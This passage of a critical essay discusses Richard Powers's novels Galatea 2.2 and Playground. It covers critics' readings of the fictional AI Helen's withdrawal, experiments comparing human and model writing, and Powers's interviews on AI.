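### Imitation and having something to say

In the novel, Helen says something of her own but fails to pass for a student. The experiments seem to show the reverse, with real models passing by fluent imitation.

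The claim about Helen needs some qualification. Powers wrote her answer, so it shows what a novelist thought such a machine might say and is no evidence of what a network would say. Even within the story, some of her words are borrowed. Her farewell comes from a letter C. wrote to Rick, which Helen once made Rick read aloud. When Lentz asks whether the bomb scare frightened her, she replies with a phrase from *Antony and Cleopatra*, "Frightened out of fear." Regnauld thinks the farewell could express a feeling or could be a pure simulation that happens to fit the occasion perfectly. The borrowing doesn't settle which it is, since people who read someone else's poem at a funeral usually mean it.

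The claim about current models is less fair. Both experiments required imitation. Jones and Bergen told the models to pass as human, and got the best results when they also supplied a character. Chakrabarty and colleagues told both people and models in detail what the excerpt should contain and which author to copy. A good imitation of Rushdie wouldn't show that an MFA graduate has nothing to say. Models have also contributed to original work, since FunSearch found a cap set that was new to mathematics.

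A fairer comparison would give a model Caliban's lines and an open question, without telling it whom to sound like. The result would still be hard to judge, because the way a chatbot usually talks, including what it says about itself, comes largely from fine-tuning. In 2023 Anthropic published a list of principles for training its Claude models. One principle favored answers that avoid implying that an AI has a personal identity or cares about keeping it. During training, a model compared pairs of answers against such principles, and further training made the preferred kind more likely. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a document that treats the models' moral status as an open question. A model could therefore describe itself differently from its predecessor because the company had changed its policy, even if both models experience the same things or nothing at all.

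For this reason, a chatbot's denial that it has feelings is poor evidence. A lament like Helen's is also poor evidence, because a model could now assemble one from many human laments and from essays about *Galatea 2.2*.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes a closely related experiment that included interviews with writers who had just learned that they preferred the machine's text. Many had come to value writing more for the process and intention behind it, and less for the quality of the result. By that standard, Helen's answer is valuable only if she meant it.

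Another comparison comes from stories that models write without being given a style to copy. In *Experimental narratives*, Beguš (2023) asked people and models to continue the same premises, in which someone creates an artificial human and then either the creator or another person falls in love with it. American crowdworkers wrote 250 stories in June 2019. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced 40 each in March 2023, and Beguš later added 50 from Meta's Llama 3.

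The GPT stories, especially GPT-4's, were more progressive about gender roles and sexuality than the human ones. Beguš notes that newer models had been trained intensively on values, which is a likely reason, although the four-year gap between the two sets of stories weakens the comparison. The models' scenarios and language were also less imaginative. Only the people wrote about loneliness, violence or copies of the dead. In one human story, a man makes a replica of a woman he lost in a fire and dresses her in the same clothes. The replica patiently puts up with this, but cannot stand being treated as "less real" than other people.

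That replica is closer to Helen than anything Beguš reports from the models. The comparison supports only a limited conclusion, because the crowdworkers were amateurs, the two GPT models are long out of date, and the prompts left the models on their default settings. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that further training can change a model's prose substantially, so its default blandness is a poor guide to what it can write.

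### Why Helen leaves

Critics disagree about why Helen withdraws, which she does twice in the novel. In *I Don't Want to Play Anymore* (2017), the literary scholar Christina Bieber Lake argues that Powers neither condemns nor glorifies technology. In her reading, people have less to fear from artificial intelligence than from their own failure to take responsibility for others, and Helen is more sensitive to others than the people around her. Helen's first withdrawal fits this reading well, because she stops after reading what one driver did to another. Rosu similarly explains the shutdown as the response of a machine that cannot cope with the horror of being human.

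Beguš attributes Helen's withdrawal to her situation. Helen knows the world only through words, and she lives only when somebody wants to talk to her. The law already treats companies and some rivers as persons without supposing they are human, but Beguš thinks nobody except Rick could accept Helen as a person, because she will never have a human body. The people in the novel can see her only as an imitation human, never as another kind of being. Beguš also considers it the strongest evidence of Helen's own will that she appeared at the examination after deciding to give up.

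Helen's examination answer supports Beguš's explanation. It is about a speaker without a body or a home, and it contains nothing about cruelty or the news. The two explanations are compatible, but Bieber Lake's better explains the refusal and Beguš's better explains the shutdown, since Helen had recovered from the news well enough to return.

The Bubble contrasts Helen's refusal with assistants that are available around the clock and meet constant demands without resistance. Current assistants only partly fit that description, because developers train them to decline some requests. In August 2025 Anthropic also let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations with persistently abusive users. Rick's treatment of Helen would not come close to meeting that condition.

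## What Powers has said about AI since

Powers worked as a programmer before he published any fiction. He told Jeffrey Williams in *The Last Generalist* (1999) that he taught himself on PLATO, the University of Illinois's network of educational computers, by going to the labs on weekends to work out how the machines worked. He left with a master's degree in English and found that employers in Boston cared more about his programming. He told The Paris Review (2002) that his freelance work included one of the first programs for trading hedged options in real time, which he wrote for an exiled Spanish prince.

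He also used a computer to analyze his own prose while working on his first novel, *Three Farmers on Their Way to a Dance* (1985). He wrote routines that counted the words in each sentence and the syllables in each word, and calculated the share of complex or compound sentences. He told Jim Neilson (1998) that he fed in the book a chapter at a time and revised until each of its three storylines had a distinct profile. The routines only measured style and wrote nothing, but Powers was using their counts to revise his sentences about ten years before he had Lentz describe human talk as canned scripts.

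Powers learned about neural networks from David Rumelhart. When The Paris Review asked where his stories start, one of his examples was a conference in Chicago where Rumelhart described "these bizarre machines" to him, years before the public had heard of them. Powers called Rumelhart the father of neural networks. That is generous, since researchers had been building them since the 1950s, but Rumelhart did help to establish backpropagation, the method Rick explains in the novel.

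### Helen as her author described her

*A dialog with Richard Powers in Honor of HAL* (Latour and Powers, 1997) is an e-mail exchange, written over several months, between Powers and the French philosopher of science Bruno Latour. HAL is the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which gives its birthplace as Urbana. The dialogue opens with the remark that a novelist has "some vested interest" in making artificial creatures that seem independent and alive.

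Powers was more specific with Neilson a year later, calling Helen "less a machine than she is a reader's invention, a projection". This is close to Lentz's claim that Rick has been supplying all the meanings himself. It also suggests that Powers did not think of her mainly as a forecast of a future machine. But he added that Helen had come to understand the horrors of existence a little, and was powerless to "bump up against or do anything about them".

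Earlier in the interview, he had used nearly the same phrase about people. He said that human beings make sense of the world by telling stories about it, but that the stories are not arbitrary, because the brain that tells them is the product of several billion years of "bumping up against the world". Together, the two remarks give a fairly clear account of what Helen lacks, since she has the stories but neither she nor any ancestor of hers has had to survive by them.

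Powers explained Helen's withdrawal differently from Bieber Lake and Beguš. After finishing the book, he wondered what had finally defeated Helen and decided it was business, which pays the bills and manufactures the books, and which none of his novels had yet addressed. He then wrote *Gain* (1998), about a chemical company and a woman dying of cancer. Helen's examination answer contains nothing about money or work, and Powers arrived at his explanation only afterward, so it is better evidence of where his interests were going than of why Helen leaves.

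Powers told Williams that he had meant *Galatea 2.2* to make fun of the "high sanctimoniousness" of literary theory while using some of its ideas. He also wanted to present the mind as "a negotiated community", constantly negotiating between what the senses take in and what language projects onto it. He thought that scholars who say culture constructs everything partly have it backwards, because something must have constructed culture. Part of him wanted to say that this was evolution, working through bodies that are much more alike than different. Powers was talking about people, but his argument raises a difficulty for Helen, who inherits the culture without the body.

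His warnings about technology in these years were about people obeying it. He told Williams that he meant his books to counter the assumption that people must do what their inventions tell them to. He also said that "what we can do doesn't have to determine what we want to do". In *Plowing the Dark* (2000), a painter who helps build a virtual world learns that the same computer language guides bombs in the Gulf War. Powers gives neither that program nor Helen any intention to harm people.

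In *A Dialogue*, Morrow and Powers (2000) discussed how people read, and Powers made a remark that happens to bear on language models. He said that a sentence means something by setting up expectations and then not quite fulfilling them, and that the reader, slightly changed, works out the gap. He compared this to information theory, the field Claude Shannon founded, which measures how surprising a word is. The same measure is used as the loss in training a language model.

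Training lowers that number. According to Powers, a sentence that a reader could predict completely would have no meaning: "No movement, no meaning." But surprise alone isn't enough, since a misprint is surprising too. A good sentence has to be improbable in a way that turns out to make sense, and the loss does not distinguish this kind of improbability from a mistake.

### *Playground* and its machine narrator

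Powers returned to AI in *Playground*, published in September 2024. Todd Keane, who narrates part of it, is a 57-year-old technology billionaire with Lewy body dementia, which is destroying his memory and speech. According to the critic Jane Ciabattari, who interviewed Powers for Literary Hub that year, Todd works as a young man at the University of Illinois on CRIK, short for "comprehensive representation of implicit knowledge". This is symbolic AI, in which people write facts and rules for a computer to reason with. It resembles Cyc, a real project that Douglas Lenat began in Texas in 1984 to enter common sense into a computer by hand. Todd therefore starts with the approach that Lentz's network was an alternative to.

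His fortune comes from a social media site, also named Playground, where users compete. His friend Rafi Young, a poet from a poor Black family in Chicago, comes up with the idea for the competition. The two get to know each other over chess at school but later fall out, and Rafi stops answering Todd's messages.

Flaunt's *Richard Powers*, an interview with an extract, includes a passage in which Todd recalls believing that he needed posts from another million users, and then a machine that could read those stories and tell him what they meant. He put hundreds of millions of dollars into it, and he addresses the result as "the child of my games". Todd's project is much closer to the making of a language model than Rick's lessons are, because the machine learns from the writing of huge numbers of strangers. But Powers published the passage almost two years after ChatGPT appeared, so he deserves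 credit for observation rather than foresight.

Todd also tells the machine about its ancestors. In a passage that The New York Review of Books quotes, he describes an early chatbot as a grandfather who "tended to hallucinate—to make things up", apologized and always promised to do better. He says some people saw "glimmers of real understanding" in it and others saw "a pathetic pattern-completer", but he doesn't say who was right.

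The machine's largest role in the book becomes clear only at the end. Cooperman (2024), in *Richard Powers Makes Your Brain His Playground*, explains that Todd addresses his italicized first-person passages to the machine, not the reader, to coach it through the story. Rafi is dead, and the machine has composed the chapters in which he lives on Makatea, an island in French Polynesia that mining companies stripped of its phosphate. It works from memories, documents, photographs and social media. The machine also tells the life of Evelyne Beaulieu, a marine biologist in her nineties whose book on the ocean Todd loved as a boy.

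In both novels, a lonely man tells a machine his life story, including the person he has lost (C. for Rick, Rafi for Todd). Helen paraphrases what Rick reads to her, answers one examination question and stops, and Rick goes back to writing novels. Todd is losing the ability to write or even remember, and his machine turns what he tells it into a narrative with invented scenes and an ending he wants. Powers has changed the machine from a reader into an author. He has also made it more obliging, since it revives a dead man for its owner, while Helen would not stay for Rick.

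### Reviewers on the machine's chapters

Niall Harrison, in *Playground by Richard Powers*, a review for the science fiction magazine Locus, found the technology's abilities "sympathetically imagined", though the ethics of building it get "a side-eye". Harrison draws an argument from Todd and Rafi's long debate. Rafi sees a chess game as a story, so a computer that masters chess has mastered a basic kind of storytelling. A computer that wins at Go, a board game with far more possible positions, has shown more creative problem-solving. After each success, people decide that the real test lies elsewhere. Harrison thinks Powers is therefore sceptical of the claim that machine learning can never produce convincing art.

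This is persuasive as a warning against overconfidence but weaker as a prediction about art, because the rules of chess and Go determine who has won, and novels have no comparable rules.

Randy Boyagoda, whose review in The Atlantic Cooperman quotes, judged the same chapters very differently. He called the machine's parts "incoherent, cliched, cloying, and condescending" and concluded that Powers had made them so on purpose. On this reading, *Playground* imitates the novel that an AI developed by a "misanthropic genius loner" would write. Boyagoda's argument convinced Cooperman. Readers on Reddit had complained that the Black characters in the Chicago chapters don't talk like Black people, and Cooperman had noticed that the book portrays the islanders in worshipful clichés. Both flaws now looked to him like a machine repeating the biases in what people had fed it.

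This explanation is clever, but it could excuse any bad sentence in the book, and it doesn't explain the good ones as well. Cooperman calls the undersea descriptions the most lyrical and engaging she has ever read, and Harrison thought Evelyne's story was some of the freshest material in the novel. Those chapters are also the machine's work. If its clichés show that machines write badly, its best pages should count as evidence against that.

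Powers's own comments don't settle the matter. He told Ciabattari that Rafi's childhood came directly from the memory of a close friend, and that Ina Aroita, an artist on Makatea, owed a lot to two Pacific Islander girls he had known at high school in Bangkok. He did not present either character as a machine's stereotype, but he could hardly have done so in a promotional interview without giving away the ending.

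David Ulin, in the Los Angeles Times, complained of a similar flatness but didn't mention the machine narrator. He found Powers "oddly neutral, even distanced" about how Big Tech helps destroy the friendship, and thought the author too often controlled the characters. Boyagoda would answer that Todd's machine controls them. The essayist in The New York Review of Books, who is mostly critical of real chatbots, called the novel's AI "a beautiful vision".

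All of these judgments are about prose that Powers wrote, so neither the chapters nor Helen's examination answer is evidence of how well a machine would write.

### Powers on AI in 2024 and 2025

Powers is not known to have directly compared Helen with a current language model, though critics and journalists have. He does not mention Helen in his published interviews about *Playground* with the Guardian, Literary Hub, Flaunt or his old university's alumni association. His remarks about AI are mostly about the place of human beings in a world with such machines, and he says almost nothing about how models are trained or whether they understand or feel.

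Powers plainly disagrees with his character Todd about defeating death. Todd dreams of "raising all the dead", an idea he got from a book Rafi once showed him. Powers told Flaunt that some people in Silicon Valley still say to hold on a little longer, because the singularity, the supposed point at which technology outruns human understanding, is coming and will defeat death. He thinks that accepting death makes everything else "infinitely dearer". Christopher Lydon (2024) made the undoing of death the novel's main question in *Playground*, an episode of the podcast *Open Source*.

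Powers gave his most compact statement of unease in the Guardian's interview, republished by AOL as *‘I no longer have to save the world’*. He said people are "about to be hemmed in by both sides", by very old evolution and very new evolution. The old kind is the living world, which people depend on and are damaging, and the new kind is AI. He was vaguer with Ciabattari. When she asked about his next project, he said that the next few years would bring "mind-boggling creations, and I'm not sure we're ready for them", and that he might not go on publishing as he had. He didn't name AI or say what the danger would be. *Playground* has a much darker line, which Ulin quotes, about "the machines that would doom us", but Powers did not go that far when speaking for himself in these interviews.

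Powers told the podcaster Mitzi Rapkin, in *Richard Powers on Catching Up with the Unconscious*, that a novel about being alive in 2024 needed both AI and the ocean because people are adding "new and unprecedented, powerful agents" to life while destroying much of its biological richness. In each of his last three novels, he questions human exceptionalism, the belief that people stand apart from everything else and that the rest of the world exists to serve them. He counted "non-human inventions" as part of the rest of the world, along with plants and animals.

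This is a change of emphasis from *Galatea 2.2*, where Rick's mistake, at least in Lentz's opinion, is to see a person in a machine. In the Guardian interview, Powers worried about the opposite mistake. He said the life sciences had ended up "abetting human exceptionalism" by refusing to compare people with other species. Evelyne reaches the same conclusion after decades of watching sea creatures.

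Both of them are talking about animals, however, and Harrison is the one who connects the point to the novel's case for AI. The connection is weaker than it looks, because a manta ray that seems curious hasn't been trained to seem so, and it shares a distant ancestor with the person watching. A language model's training would probably make it sound like a person even if it had nothing in common with one.

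Powers went furthest in 2025, in the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Mother Ocean*. The interviewer asked what the ocean and AI have in common, and he replied, "AI started in the ocean along with the rest of us." He described a single evolving web, from the earliest cells to present-day digital creations, that explores its surroundings "through play and other forms of intelligence". In 1998 he had used evolution to explain what a human storyteller has and Helen lacks, but here he included AI in the same evolutionary history.

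In one sense the claim is true of anything people make, since human ancestors came out of the sea. The part about play is more informative, and it fits some programs well. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, first learned from records of human games, and its successor AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing against itself. The description fits the main training of a language model less well, because the text is fixed in advance and the model only predicts it. Play comes in later, when developers have a model try many answers to a problem and reward the ones that work.
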